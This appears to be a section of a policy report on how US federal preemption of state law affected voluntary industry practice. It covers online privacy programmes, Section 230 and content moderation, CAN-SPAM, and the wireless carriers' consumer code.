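The FTC dropped its recommendation under Timothy Muris, who became chairman in 2001. That October he said it was "too soon" to conclude that a workable law was possible (Federal Trade Commission, 2001). He promised instead to spend 50% more of the agency's resources on privacy and to enforce existing laws and companies' own promises. Chief Marketer's *FTC Chairman Calls for Moderate Privacy Agenda* (2001) quoted him as saying that the internet's slowing growth made it more important to understand what a privacy law would cost.

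Privacy groups and some of the FTC chief's fellow commissioners replied that the lack of a privacy law would penalise companies that already treated data fairly, according to Government Technology's *FTC Chiefs New Privacy Agenda Attacked*. A company that asks permission before selling customer lists earns less from them than a rival that does not ask.

Privacy bills were still pending in mid-2002, when Muris argued against them in a speech. He wanted the federal agency to concentrate on harmful misuse of data, such as identity theft, instead of on collection. Congress passed no general online privacy law. Within about eighteen months, the agency had gone from asking for binding rules to advising against them, which changed the companies' incentives.

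### Programmes built under threat

The Network Advertising Initiative is the clearest case of a programme that grew and shrank with federal attention. Its members were advertising networks, companies that place advertisements on many unrelated sites and can track visitors from site to site. Eight of them announced the initiative at an FTC workshop in November 1999 and negotiated its rules with government staff over the following months.

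Members promised to require the sites that carried their advertisements to tell visitors about the tracking and offer a way to opt out. They also agreed not to build profiles from identifiable data about people's health, finances or sex lives. An outside body would enforce the rules. If none was available within six months, members would submit to audits and publish the results. The Federal Trade Commission praised the scheme in *Online Profiling* (2000), noting that members handled over 90% of the industry's business. It still asked Congress for a backstop law, because a voluntary scheme could not bind the rest of the industry, new companies or members that left.

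Nine companies had signed the initiative's rules in July 2000, but it had only two members in both 2002 and 2003 (Dixon, 2007, *The Network Advertising Initiative*). *Many Failures* (Gellman and Dixon, 2011) reports that the initiative gave enforcement to TRUSTe, a company that licensed privacy seals to websites and was itself a member for a year. TRUSTe published less and less about complaints and stopped reporting them separately in 2006. Gellman and Dixon found no evidence that anyone carried out the promised audits. Membership later recovered through associate members, who did not have to follow all the rules and by 2006 outnumbered the full members.

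The rules did not change for seven years. Their main protection was an opt-out cookie, a file that told a network not to track the visitor, and people who cleared their cookies deleted it without knowing. Meanwhile, advertisers adopted other tracking methods, such as files stored by the Flash video player. ClickZ's *States Could Target Behavioral Sector as Industry Battles for Self-Regulation* reported that when Dixon criticised the scheme, its director, Trevor Hughes, answered that it was "not a one-size fits-all solution". He said that the initiative had designed the opt-out tool for what it called online preference marketing. He was right, but this was a freeze, because the protection still existed while covering a shrinking share of the tracking.

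Federal interest returned with an FTC workshop in November 2007, followed by proposed guidelines for the industry. Several companies joined the initiative that year or said they would. ClickZ's *Behavioral Targeting Firms to Reassess Self-Regulation Rules* lists AOL and Yahoo as members and Google as about to join, and reports that the initiative was preparing new rules partly in response to the FTC's proposals. In April 2008 the initiative published a draft and asked for public comment, which it had not done in 2000. The prospect of a rule was enough to bring companies back, but no binding rule followed. As of January 2009, no federal regulation dealt specifically with this kind of advertising, and the FTC still preferred self-regulation (Congressional Research Service, 2009).

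Other programmes followed a similar timeline. The Online Privacy Alliance, a coalition of more than 60 companies and trade associations, began in 1998 and wrote guidelines that the seal programmes adopted. It shows little sign of activity after 2001. The Privacy Leadership Initiative began in June 2000, a month after the FTC asked for a law. Its backers, including IBM, Ford and Procter & Gamble, announced a $30–40 million publicity campaign and handed the work to others in mid-2002.

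The seal run by the Better Business Bureau, a network of business-funded complaint bodies, lasted longer and had stricter requirements. Companies had to accept outside verification and a formal procedure for customers' complaints. The program had 244 participating companies in 2000 and stopped taking applications in 2007. Gellman and Dixon suspect that its strictness kept companies away. TRUSTe grew faster but was less strict. The researcher Ben Edelman reported in 2006 that one security company rated 5.4% of TRUSTe-certified sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the other sites on his list. This is adverse selection, as in the chemical industry's code.

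It is harder to tell why the Individual Reference Services Group ended. Its fourteen member companies, including the three national credit bureaus, sold information for identifying and locating people. The group adopted rules in 1997, and the FTC advised Congress to give them a chance. It dissolved in September 2001, saying that the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, a law on financial privacy, had made its rules unnecessary. Gellman and Dixon call that statement deceptive, arguing that the companies were not financial institutions under the act. But the group had sued to overturn the FTC's rules under the act, and in 2001 it lost before a federal judge who accepted that credit bureaus were covered. For the credit bureaus, binding law had therefore replaced some of what the group did, but the group's explanation was weaker for its other members.

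Gellman and Dixon write as privacy advocates and count every programme that closed as a failure. Still, the dates fit the theory that companies build joint programmes to prevent a law and stop paying for them once the threat of one passes. The technology crash of 2000–01 is a rival explanation. It hit advertising networks hard, and several of the initiative's founders closed or merged, so some members disappeared rather than chose to leave. But the crash does not explain why the remaining programmes stopped audits and let their rules become outdated.

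In his dissent from the July 2000 report, Swindle feared the reverse, that asking Congress for a law would give companies a reason to stop regulating themselves. But the Privacy Leadership Initiative started after the first such request, and the Network Advertising Initiative lost most of its members only after the second request faded. A company that is certain of a law may well stop spending on alternatives, but these companies were never certain that Congress would pass one.

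### A survey that points the other way

In December 2001 the Progress and Freedom Foundation, a Washington think tank, had the accounting firm Ernst & Young repeat the FTC's survey. The State Department's International Information Programs republished the results in *Web Survey Finds Decline in Collection of Private Information* (2002). They seem to contradict the view that online privacy practices got worse.

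| Measure | Busiest sites, 2000 | Busiest sites, 2001 | Random sample, 2000 | Random sample, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect personal data other than email addresses | 96% | 84% | 87% | 74% |
| Have third-party cookies | 78% | 48% | 57% | 25% |
| Ask permission before sharing data with third parties (opt-in) | 15% | 32% | 11% | 18% |
| Let people object to such sharing (opt-out) | 49% | 30% | 59% | 53% |
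| Display a privacy seal | 45% | About the same | 8% | 12% |

Muris used these figures in 2002 to argue that companies were improving without a law. His staff had compared 13 measures for the busiest sites and found progress on 11.

The sponsoring foundation had an interest in that conclusion. It generally opposed government regulation of the internet, and its donors included AOL Time Warner, IBM, Intel and Oracle, according to CBS News' *Internet Privacy Improves A Bit*. But Ernst & Young followed the FTC's method closely, and whether a site places a third-party cookie is a matter of fact. The foundation also published results that did not help its case, such as the slow spread of seals. Its interest gives more reason to doubt its explanation, that companies were responding to customers' concerns, than to doubt the counts.

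The slump is another possible explanation. The foundation also raised it, suggesting that companies might have overestimated the value of personal data. A site that cannot sell its visitors' profiles has little reason to collect them. Fewer advertising networks would also mean fewer third-party cookies, even if attitudes to privacy had not changed. The fall from 57% to 25% in the random sample, in under two years, looks more like the result of a collapsing market than of greater concern for privacy. The foundation also warned that the September 11 attacks, three months before the survey, might have changed attitudes to privacy.

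The survey's timing matters even more. Muris announced his change of policy in October 2001 and Ernst & Young visited the sites in December, so the findings mostly reflected decisions that companies had made while the FTC was still asking for a law. The survey therefore provides evidence about the end of the threat period, but little about the years from 2002 to 2007, when the programmes were at their weakest.

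Even so, the joint programmes and the websites' own practices could well have moved in different directions, because they cost different amounts and served different audiences. A company that wrote a privacy policy in 1999 could leave it on its site for almost nothing, and customers could see it. Audits, complaint procedures and membership fees cost money every year, and hardly any customers noticed them. Their main audience was policymakers in Washington. Once those policymakers lost interest, a company could drop the audits but keep its privacy policy posted, and a survey that counted policies would miss the change.

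Technology companies also put pressure on websites. About a quarter of the busiest sites in the 2001 survey had already adopted P3P, a format that let browsers read a site's privacy policy automatically. Microsoft's new browser by default blocked many third-party cookies that lacked a P3P policy, which gave sites that relied on those cookies an immediate reason to adopt the format. Gellman and Dixon report that a 2010 study found widespread errors and many sites whose P3P statements misrepresented their practices. Browsers could check that a statement existed but not whether it was true, so P3P did more to standardise how companies described their practices than to standardise the practices themselves.

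### Laws that limited the states

Credit reporting shows how federal preemption can work when a substantial federal law is already in place. The Fair Credit Reporting Act already governed who could see a person's credit history and required lenders to tell applicants when a credit report counted against them. In 1996 Congress barred states from adding rules on a list of subjects, including these notices and the sharing of data among companies with the same owner. The bar was due to expire at the start of 2004, but in 2003 Congress made it permanent and at the same time gave consumers new rights, such as a free credit report every year.

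Under this ceiling, companies mostly complied with the federal law. Muris reported that in the early 2000s the FTC checked 15 landlords in five cities and found that all had procedures for sending the required notices. Some had not realised they also had to send a notice when a report led them to change the terms of a lease, and they corrected this when told. Fifteen landlords are too few to represent the industry, and the FTC checked only compliance, so its review cannot show whether any landlord did more than the law required.

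Credit freezes, a subject Congress had left open, offer better evidence of voluntary practice. In the early 2000s states began to give people the right to freeze their credit files, which stops a thief from opening accounts in their name. By late 2007 most states had such a law, and the three national credit bureaus then offered freezes in the remaining states. Once they had built the system for most of the country, extending it cost them little and weakened the case for more laws. In 2018 Congress made freezes free nationwide and overrode the state versions. If the 1996 ceiling had covered freezes, there might have been no state freeze laws for the bureaus to build on.

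The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires sites that collect data from children under 13 to tell parents what they collect, get a parent's consent first and let parents have the data deleted. States may not impose liability that is inconsistent with the act, but a federal appeals court held in 2023 that people may still sue under state laws that forbid the same conduct.

Children's sites changed quickly after the rules took effect in April 2000. Among sites that collected children's data, the share with a privacy policy rose from 24% in 1998 to nearly 90% in 2002. But no such law covered the busiest general sites, and their share had already risen from 44% to 97% by 2000. The threat of a law and the wish to reassure customers were apparently enough to make those sites post policies.

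In 1998, however, only 1% of children's sites required a parent's permission before collecting or disclosing a child's data, so the act's consent rule imposed a practice that companies had scarcely begun to adopt on their own. Complying was also expensive. Swindle cited press reports that small companies were closing their children's services, and one lawyer's estimate that compliance would cost her clients $60,000 to $100,000 a year. By 2002 only about half of the sites met the act's specific notice requirements, such as telling parents that they could review their child's data.

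The act also let industry groups run their own compliance programmes if the FTC approved them. Few companies joined. Members had to obey the same rules as everyone else and also pay for the programme, so joining could not help them avoid regulation. Unlike most of the voluntary programmes, however, these survived and gave the public a formal say in them.

### Laws that let states go further

Congress set minimum privacy standards for finance and health that states may exceed. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, for example, requires financial companies to send customers a yearly privacy notice and let them refuse some kinds of sharing. Companies did what the law literally required. In 2001 they sent more than a billion notices, which Muris described as junk mail to most recipients. He thought companies had written many of them for regulators and lawyers. If companies had seen careful notices as a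 way to win customers, some should have competed to write clear ones, but few did.

In 2003 California used the freedom that the floor gave it to require financial companies to get a customer's permission before sharing data with outside firms, and to let customers opt out of sharing within a corporate group. Banks sued over the rule on corporate groups, and in 2005 a federal appeals court held that the credit-reporting ceiling overrode it for credit-report information. One transaction can fall under a floor in one statute and a ceiling in another, and a bank's lawyers will try to have the ceiling applied.

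Federal health privacy rules under HIPAA, a 1996 statute, let stricter state laws stand. The rules bind doctors, hospitals, insurers and the firms that work for them, but usually not websites that only offer health information. The 1998 survey had found that 88% of such sites collected personal data and only 14% disclosed anything about it. When the drug maker Eli Lilly closed an email service that reminded people to take their medicine, it sent a message that revealed the addresses of all subscribers, including users of its Prozac site, to one another. The FTC had no health privacy rule to apply, so it relied on Lilly's own promise to keep data secure. The 2002 settlement required Lilly to set up a security programme.

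These four laws suggest that voluntary practice beyond the legal minimum is likely to come from states' freedom to require more. The credit bureaus extended freezes to the whole country because some states had been free to require them. The laws do not show that companies behave better under floors than under ceilings, because Congress set a federal rule in all four cases and the rules differ greatly in what they require.

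### How California filled the gap

The California Online Privacy Protection Act, passed in 2003 and in force from July 2004, requires any commercial website that collects personal data from Californians to post a privacy policy and follow it. It made little sense for national companies to exclude Californians, so the law reached most of the country's sites. It required nothing new of the leading sites, since 97% of the busiest sites already had a privacy policy in 2000. It affected the sites that had not adopted the practice voluntarily, as the FTC had wanted a federal law to do. California could make a common voluntary practice mandatory only because Congress had not preempted the subject.

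No law required websites to honor Do Not Track, a signal that a browser could send to ask them not to track its user, so companies had to agree on how to treat it. In 2010 FTC staff said that either legislation or "robust, enforceable self-regulation" could provide it. Browser makers added the signal, but advertisers, browser makers and privacy groups never agreed on what a site had to do on receiving it, and most sites ignored it. In 2013 California required sites to disclose how they responded to the signal, but not to honor it. The technical group working on a standard closed in 2019.

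A later signal, the Global Privacy Control, serves much the same purpose but is backed by a statute. The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 gave people a right to stop companies from selling their data, and the state's rules require companies to treat the signal as a use of that right. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid to settle the state's claim that, among other things, it had ignored the signal. The engineering was no harder in 2012 than in 2022, but in 2012 advertisers had no reason to give up revenue that their competitors would keep.

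California's 2018 privacy act also changed practice in other states. Microsoft announced in 2019 that it would extend the act's main rights to all its customers in the United States. This was easier for Microsoft than for an advertising company, because Microsoft earned most of its money from software and services. Many other companies gave the new rights only to residents of the states that required them. More than a dozen states have since passed general privacy acts, most of them less strict than California's, so companies must either follow the strictest law everywhere or use different procedures in different states.

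That choice gave companies a strong reason to want a federal law that would preempt state laws, and California a strong reason to resist one. In 2022 a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. The bill would have limited the data companies could collect and replaced most state privacy acts. Californian officials objected that it would weaken protections their residents already had and stop the state from improving them, and the full House never voted on it. A similar proposal failed in 2024. Companies and most state officials could accept a federal privacy law in principle, but California wanted one that let states set stricter rules.

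Each state privacy law passed during the stalemate gave companies more to gain from preemption and gave more states something to lose, which made a settlement harder to reach. The wide margin of the committee vote suggests that legislators would trade substantial federal duties for preemption once state laws had made going without it burdensome enough. In 2000 the states had passed almost no such laws, so companies had little reason to offer that trade and had offered the Network Advertising Initiative instead.

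## Did shielding internet companies from state law lead them to police themselves?

Congress left most online privacy to the states, but in 1996 it overrode them on who is responsible for what users post. Section 230 of the Communications Act protects websites and other online services from most lawsuits over material their users supply, and it displaces state laws that would allow such suits. Its sponsors wanted companies to remove offensive material voluntarily and thought the fear of lawsuits was stopping them. Over the next thirty years, Congress narrowed this immunity only once, while companies built large moderation systems and some later cut them back.

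### The ruling behind the law

Under libel law, a publisher such as a newspaper is liable for everything it prints, while a distributor such as a bookshop is liable only for material that it knew, or had reason to know, was unlawful. In 1991 a federal court treated CompuServe, an early online service, as a distributor. Its rival Prodigy marketed itself to families and used filtering software and moderators to remove messages that broke its rules. When a user posted damaging claims about the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont, the firm sued Prodigy for $200 million. In May 1995 a New York judge ruled that Prodigy had become a publisher by moderating, and was liable even for posts that nobody at the company had read.

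The ruling bound no other court, and the firm, which had asked for $200 million, agreed to drop its suit that October (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements*, 1995). But members of Congress expected other services to protect themselves by moderating less.

Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden wrote an amendment to reverse the ruling, and the House adopted it 420 to 4 (Kosseff, 2020, *The PACT Act and Section 230*, Senate testimony by a historian of the law). The Senate preferred to make it a crime to send indecent material to children. Congress enacted both measures, but in 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the main indecency provisions as a violation of free speech, which left companies with the protection but without the duty the Senate had wanted to attach to it.

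### What the immunity covers

Section 230 forbids courts to treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided, which protects the service when it leaves harmful material up. A separate provision protects good-faith decisions to take down material the service considers obscene, violent, harassing "or otherwise objectionable". A company can therefore moderate strictly, loosely or not at all, with roughly the same legal risk.

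The statute also bars liability "under any State or local law that is inconsistent with this section". *Section 230* (Brannon and Holmes, 2024), a report for Congress, lists exceptions including federal criminal law, intellectual property and, since 2018, some sex-trafficking claims. For most other harmful posts, Congress blocked state injury suits, state statutes and even state prosecutions of the service, and supplied no federal safety rule in their place.

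A case about a hoax determined how much state law the clause displaced. In April 1995, days after a bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, an unknown person posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts that joked about the attack. The advertisements told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran, who knew nothing about them. The company removed the first one, but others followed, and by the end of the month Zeran was receiving an abusive call about every two minutes. He argued that Section 230 had abolished only publisher liability, so America Online became liable as a distributor once he complained.

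*Zeran v. America Online* (Wilkinson, 1997), a federal appeals court opinion, rejected the argument that Section 230 left services liable as distributors once they were notified of unlawful content. The court reasoned that such liability would encourage a service to delete whatever anyone complained about, lawful or not, and to avoid searching for bad material, since each discovery would add to its legal risk. Courts across the country adopted this reading, but critics still dispute it. Hawley (2026), a senator's brief in a Supreme Court case about child abuse images on Twitter, argued that distributor liability had survived Section 230.

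The broad reading of Section 230 also made it harder for users to hold internet companies to their own promises, as airline passengers can hold airlines to theirs. Goldman notes in *The United States' Approach to "Platform" Regulation* that some courts have used Section 230 to dismiss private suits alleging that a service broke its public promises about users' content. Courts have been more willing to let a claim proceed when an employee personally promised a victim that the company would act. A company could therefore publish strict rules and enforce them carelessly with little legal risk from its users, although the FTC could still pursue it for deception.

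### What the platforms built

For more than a decade the largest platforms built modest moderation systems. Facebook, founded in 2004, had no specialised moderation team until November 2009, when it set up one with about twelve people. YouTube had a policy team earlier, and in 2006 its staff were debating which violent videos had enough news value to stay up. Twitter had no internal process for reviewing posts and presented that as a principle. All three had the same immunity. People who ran the early systems at YouTube and Facebook later gave reasons for moderating that were unrelated to the threat of law. They felt responsible for the site and thought users would leave if they found it disgusting.

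Large-scale hiring came later, and it followed particular events.

| When | What happened | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| April–May 2017 | Users posted or streamed killings on Facebook | Facebook said it would add 3,000 reviewers to its 4,500 |
| September–October 2017 | Facebook disclosed that Russian operatives had bought political advertisements | It planned to double its safety and security staff to 20,000 |
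| November–December 2017 | Advertisers left YouTube over predatory comments on videos of children | Google planned to have more than 10,000 people working on harmful content |
| January 2018 | Germany began fully enforcing a law with fines of up to €50 million for failing to remove illegal posts | Facebook had about 1,200 reviewers in Germany, roughly a sixth of its total |

These pressures overlapped, since a scandal alarms both advertisers and politicians. Germany offers the clearest evidence, because Facebook put far more reviewers there than the country's share of its users would explain. Immunity probably made the hiring less risky, because a company could pay thousands of people to read posts without creating evidence against itself each time. But immunity had offered that protection since 1996, so it cannot explain why companies hired in 2017.

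Threats to repeal the immunity are a weaker explanation for self-policing. Joe Biden called for revoking it in January 2020, and Donald Trump signed an order against it that May. But Brannon and Holmes found that some bills would have pushed companies to remove more material and others to remove less, so a company that moderated more to please one group of legislators would have angered the other. Companies can head off a law through voluntary restraint only if the law's supporters agree on what they want.

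In 2009 Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA, which detects known child abuse images by comparing their digital fingerprints with those of new uploads. Microsoft (2009) announced that it was donating the tool to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects reports of such material. In May 2011 Facebook became the first online service outside Microsoft to adopt it. Microsoft (2011) then urged the public to ask legislators to "encourage voluntary action", implying that they should not require it.

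Section 230 has never protected anyone from federal criminal law, including the laws against child abuse images. A separate federal statute requires services to report such images when they find them but does not require them to look for any, so scanning is voluntary. The Tech Coalition's *An Update on Voluntary Detection of CSAM* reports that 57% of its member companies use software that can recognise previously unknown images, which is harder than matching known ones. The coalition exists to fight child abuse online, so its members are probably more active than other companies.

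Even here, practice varies widely. The national centre received about 36 million reports in 2023, most of them from Facebook and Instagram, while Apple sent 267. Apple announced in 2021 that it would check photos being uploaded to its online storage, but dropped the plan in 2022 after privacy experts objected. Private storage and encrypted messages are harder to check than public posts, but the gap also reflects Apple's decision not to go ahead, which the law allowed.

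Transparency reports began as accounts of government demands. Google published its first in 2010, Twitter followed in 2012 and Facebook in 2013, the year Edward Snowden's leaks exposed American surveillance of internet users. YouTube and Facebook did not start publishing regular counts of the posts they removed under their own rules until April and May 2018. The scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data, had broken in March, and the first reports required by the German law were due in July. The European Union's Digital Services Act later made such reports compulsory for large platforms, so publishing them is no longer good evidence of voluntary practice.

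### Cutting back under the same immunity

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now called X, in October 2022. By the following May it had cut its trust and safety staff by about 30% worldwide, and its trust and safety engineers by about 80%, according to figures that Australia's online safety regulator forced it to provide. In June 2023 YouTube stopped removing false claims that fraud had decided earlier American presidential elections. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech.

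Congress did not change Section 230 during these years, and the law protected X's decision to remove less as it had protected Twitter's earlier decision to remove more. Some of the cuts were part of wider layoffs in the technology industry, and X's new owner wanted looser rules. Political pressure had also reversed. Texas and Florida had passed laws in 2021 to stop large platforms from removing some lawful posts, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented the company's changes as a response to the 2024 election. By then a company that moderated less could expect fewer attacks from the party in power.

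Advertisers also lost some of their influence. Many left X after the takeover, and in August 2024 X sued an advertising industry group that had set common standards for where brands should appear. The group closed within days, ending a joint arrangement that advertisers had used to press platforms to control harmful content without any law requiring it.

Companies relaxed their policing mainly on speech that is offensive but lawful, and kept it up, or said they did, where federal criminal law still applied. Meta said it would keep using automated detection for terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and fraud, and would mostly wait for users to report lesser violations. X reported suspending 12.4 million accounts over child sexual exploitation in 2023, up from 2.3 million in 2022, though the rise may partly reflect more abuse on the site.

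Meta's own estimates show only small effects. Violent and graphic posts rose from 0.06–0.07% of content views on Facebook at the end of 2024 to about 0.09% in early 2025. The estimates count only posts that break the current rules, so relaxing a rule can lower the figure even if users see the same posts as before.

### The case for the immunity and the case against

Defenders of Section 230 argue that companies would moderate less, or much more crudely, if they could be sued. Kosseff and Wilkinson think that a social media site liable for whatever its moderators noticed might choose not to review posts. Goldman calls this the moderator's dilemma. In Santa Clara Magazine's *The Internet's Last True Believer*, he explains that Section 230 lets a service try to moderate and fail, or not try at all.

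Goldman (2019) argues in *Why Section 230 Is Better Than the First Amendment* that Section 230 protects companies against more claims than the First Amendment would and ends cases sooner. Early dismissal matters most to small companies that cannot afford a trial. *Want to Kill Facebook and Google* (2019) adds that a new website can open without buying elaborate filters or hiring many moderators. That helps competition, but it also means the immunity protects services that have hardly any safety practice.

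Citron and Wittes (2017), in *The Internet Will Not Break*, accept that Section 230's immunity helped online speech and innovation, but object that courts extended it to companies that never tried to act as the "Good Samaritans" named in its heading. Backpage, a classified-advertising site, carried much of the country's online advertising for illegal commercial sex. Evidence indicated that it had removed posts discouraging sex trafficking and stripped identifying data from photographs. A federal appeals court called the plaintiffs' case persuasive but still held that the site was immune. In another case, a man's former boyfriend impersonated him on a dating app, and about 1,100 strangers responded. The victim contacted the company about 100 times, received only an automated reply, and lost in court because of Section 230.

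Citron and Wittes would keep the immunity only for services that take reasonable steps against unlawful use. The dispute is largely over whether companies would respond by moderating better or by deleting anything risky, and both sides can cite copyright law as evidence.

Section 230 does not cover federal copyright claims. A 1998 statute protects services from those claims only if they meet certain conditions, such as removing infringing material when the owner complains. Large platforms all built procedures for doing so. In 2007, the year the media company Viacom sued it for more than $1 billion, YouTube went further and introduced a system that checks uploads against owners' files. Contrary to what Wilkinson's reasoning would suggest, the prospect of liability did not stop YouTube from looking for infringing videos. But services also remove lawful material after mistaken or dishonest complaints,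 as he predicted.

Europe has never had an equivalent of Section 230. Under EU rules dating from 2000, a hosting service can become liable if it knows about illegal material and leaves it up, yet American platforms have still moderated there on a large scale. That weakens the claim that moderation depends on broad immunity. But when the EU updated its rules in 2022, it added a clause saying that a service does not lose protection merely because it voluntarily looks for illegal content. European legislators evidently took seriously the fear raised by the Prodigy case, that moderating could make a service liable, but they addressed it with a much narrower protection.

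### When liability returned

In 2018 Congress passed FOSTA, which removed part of internet companies' immunity from claims and state prosecutions related to sex trafficking and made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote prostitution. The law made it riskier for a company to learn that some of its users were selling sex. Days after the Senate passed it, Craigslist closed its American personal ads section, saying that it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. Reddit banned several discussion groups about paid sex.

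These companies stopped hosting the activity instead of screening it better. *Dear President Biden* (2021), an appeal to save Section 230, argues that FOSTA hampered efforts to rescue trafficking victims and harmed sex workers, but it offers little data on those effects. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that federal prosecutors had used the crime FOSTA created only once, partly because they could already use older statutes. Federal agents had seized Backpage five days before the president signed FOSTA.

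Courts have also allowed some claims about a service's design rather than its users' posts, with mixed results. Snapchat offered a filter that displayed how fast a user was travelling. The parents of young men who died in a high-speed crash sued over it, and in May 2021 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not bar the case. Snapchat's owner withdrew the filter the next month, saying that few people used it. Omegle, which paired strangers for video chats, faced a similar claim from a woman it had matched with a predator when she was a child. Pairing strangers was its whole business, and it closed in November 2023 as it settled the case.

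### The federal spam law

The federal CAN-SPAM Act replaced stricter state rules with a weaker national one. By 2003 more than thirty states had laws on commercial email. California's, the toughest, would have banned advertising email sent without the recipient's prior consent and let recipients sue for $1,000 a message. It was due to take effect on January 1, 2004, but CAN-SPAM took effect that day and displaced it.

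CAN-SPAM lets a company email people advertisements until they object. Senders must use honest subject lines, give a postal address and honour a request to stop within ten business days. States may still punish false or deceptive email, but they may not require consent. Recipients cannot sue, and the main enforcers are the FTC, state attorneys general and internet providers.

Compliance with the CAN-SPAM Act depended heavily on who was sending the email. In 2005 the FTC tested 100 large online retailers, which had reputations to protect, and found that 89% honoured all its requests to stop sending email. MX Logic, an email-filter company, found that only about 3% of the unsolicited commercial email it examined in 2004 complied with the act, and about 4% in 2005. Many of the spammers who ignored the federal law would presumably have ignored California's too.

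MX Logic also reported that spam fell from about 77% of the email it handled in 2004 to about 67% in 2005. The law does not seem to be the main reason, because compliance had barely changed. The FTC told Congress in 2005 that less spam was reaching people and gave much of the credit to better filters. But filters do not necessarily reduce the amount sent, and spam's share of email rose again later in the decade. In November 2008, internet providers disconnected McColo, a California company that hosted the control systems for several large spam networks. Worldwide spam fell by more than half almost immediately, then recovered over the following months.

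Canada's consent law, which took effect in July 2014, shows what a similar rule might have changed in the United States. The security company Cloudmark reported that Canadians received 29% less email the following year, including legitimate marketing. Spam sent from Canada fell by 37%. This year-to-year comparison cannot rule out other causes, but it suggests that a consent rule restrains identifiable businesses, which CAN-SPAM had freed from California's rule.

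Email providers eventually set some stricter terms themselves. Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to prove where their messages come from, offer one-click unsubscribing and keep spam complaints below 0.3%. Both companies have their own reasons to act, since spam drives away users and costs money to store. Marketers that ignore the requirements may have their email sent to the spam folder, a penalty that reaches far more senders than the FTC could sue. The requirements helped standardize marketing email, but the law still does not require a recipient's consent.

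### A ban on taxes

Supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws often cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred states from adding taxes on internet access and from taxing online sales in discriminatory ways. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a paper for a think tank that opposes such a moratorium, notes that the act covered one well-defined activity and had an expiry date. Because the act dealt with taxes rather than safety, it is poor evidence about voluntary safety practice. It is more useful as a warning that temporary bans can become permanent. Congress first enacted the ban for three years, extended it repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. It had earlier done the same with its limits on state credit-reporting laws.

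## What did phone and broadband companies do when states were barred from regulating them?

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates phone and internet companies and can sometimes override state law without a new act of Congress. Congress barred states from regulating mobile phone prices in 1993. The FCC stopped Minnesota from regulating an internet calling company in 2004, and in 2017 it tried to bar all states from making their own rules on how broadband providers treat internet traffic. Each time, the companies made public promises about the subject in dispute.

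### A code for mobile phones

The 1993 law barred states from controlling which mobile carriers could enter the market and what they charged. It still let states regulate the "other terms and conditions" of service, such as contracts, bills and advertising. A state could ask the FCC for permission to keep regulating prices. California and several others did, and the FCC turned them all down in 1995.

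By 2003 state regulators were turning to the subjects they still controlled. In July their national association, NARUC, passed resolutions on best practices for wireless companies. A month later it urged the carriers' trade association, now called CTIA, to include all of those ideas in a voluntary code that CTIA was about to publish (Gregson, 2003, *NARUC asks CTIA to coordinate on code of conduct*). CTIA released the ten-point code on September 9. AP reported that the code aimed to improve customer service and head off possible government regulation. CTIA's president, Tom Wheeler, said it showed that the industry could police itself.

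Carriers that signed the code promised to disclose their rates, publish coverage maps and give new customers at least 14 days to cancel. They also promised to list taxes separately from their own charges and to let customers leave without penalty if the carrier made the contract significantly worse. States could still legislate on these subjects. The carriers promised nothing about prices, which preemption already barred states from regulating, or about how many calls their networks dropped. Consumers Union's *CU Says Cell Phone Industry’s Voluntary Code Does Nothing* (2003) objected that the code was vague and had no way to hold carriers to it.

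California began work on its own rules in February 2000, more than three years before the code, so the carriers knew when they wrote it that binding rules were possible. If they hoped the code would stop California, it did not, because on May 27, 2004, the state's utilities commission voted 3–2 for a telecommunications "bill of rights" with detailed consumer protection rules for mobile and ordinary phone companies. RCR Wireless News' *Calif. bill of rights issue likely to spill into 2005* (2004) described the decision as a reversal of the deregulation that the 1993 federal law had encouraged. Two months later, the attorneys general of 32 states settled an investigation of Verizon Wireless, Cingular and Sprint. The three carriers agreed to coverage maps and a 14-day right to cancel, much as the code already promised, but the states could enforce the new agreement in court.

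The California rules barely took effect. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger opposed them and the carriers sued. *PUC Shelves Phone Rules* (Pham, 2005) reports that the commission suspended them by three votes to one on January 27, 2005. Consumer Reports' *California regulators send consumers back to cell hell* (2005) notes that two of the three commissioners who had voted for the rules had left by then. A milder version followed in 2006, centered on consumer education, a fraud unit and longer hours for the complaints hotline.

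Nothing suggests that the voluntary code persuaded the commissioners. A draft decision by the California Public Utilities Commission noted that complaints about wireless service rose 63% in 2004, the first full year of the code. The increase does not prove that the code failed, because mobile use was growing fast and customers had just gained the right to keep their numbers when they switched carriers, which led to many botched transfers.

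The carriers also tried to widen the 1993 federal ban on state price regulation. In comments on the California rules, they argued that a new FCC order on phone bills had made state billing rules a form of price regulation. The state's attorney general replied that the order did not affect general consumer law. In 2006 a federal appeals court overturned the part of the order that blocked state rules on separate charges in phone bills, holding that such rules governed terms and conditions, not prices. By then California had given up its stricter rules.

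CTIA's consumer code remained in use after the threat of state legislation had passed. CTIA extended it to data and prepaid service in 2010, and the *Consumer Code for Wireless Service* (2020) was an exhibit in a 2023 South Dakota utilities case. One reason the code lasted is that the FCC decided in March 2005 that carriers seeking federal subsidies for serving rural areas had to show a commitment to consumer protection, and that wireless carriers could do so by promising to follow the code. Following it could therefore help a carrier qualify for subsidies, whether or not any state threatened to legislate.

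The larger additions came after pressure from Washington. In 2010 the FCC proposed to make carriers warn customers who were about to run up unexpected charges. A year later CTIA added such alerts to the code, and the agency shelved its proposal. In November 2013 Wheeler, by then chairman of the FCC, told the industry to adopt a policy on unlocking phones for use on other networks or face regulation. It agreed within a month. States were barred from regulating prices throughout, so the threat of federal regulation alone was enough to improve the code, but only on the subjects the agency chose to press.

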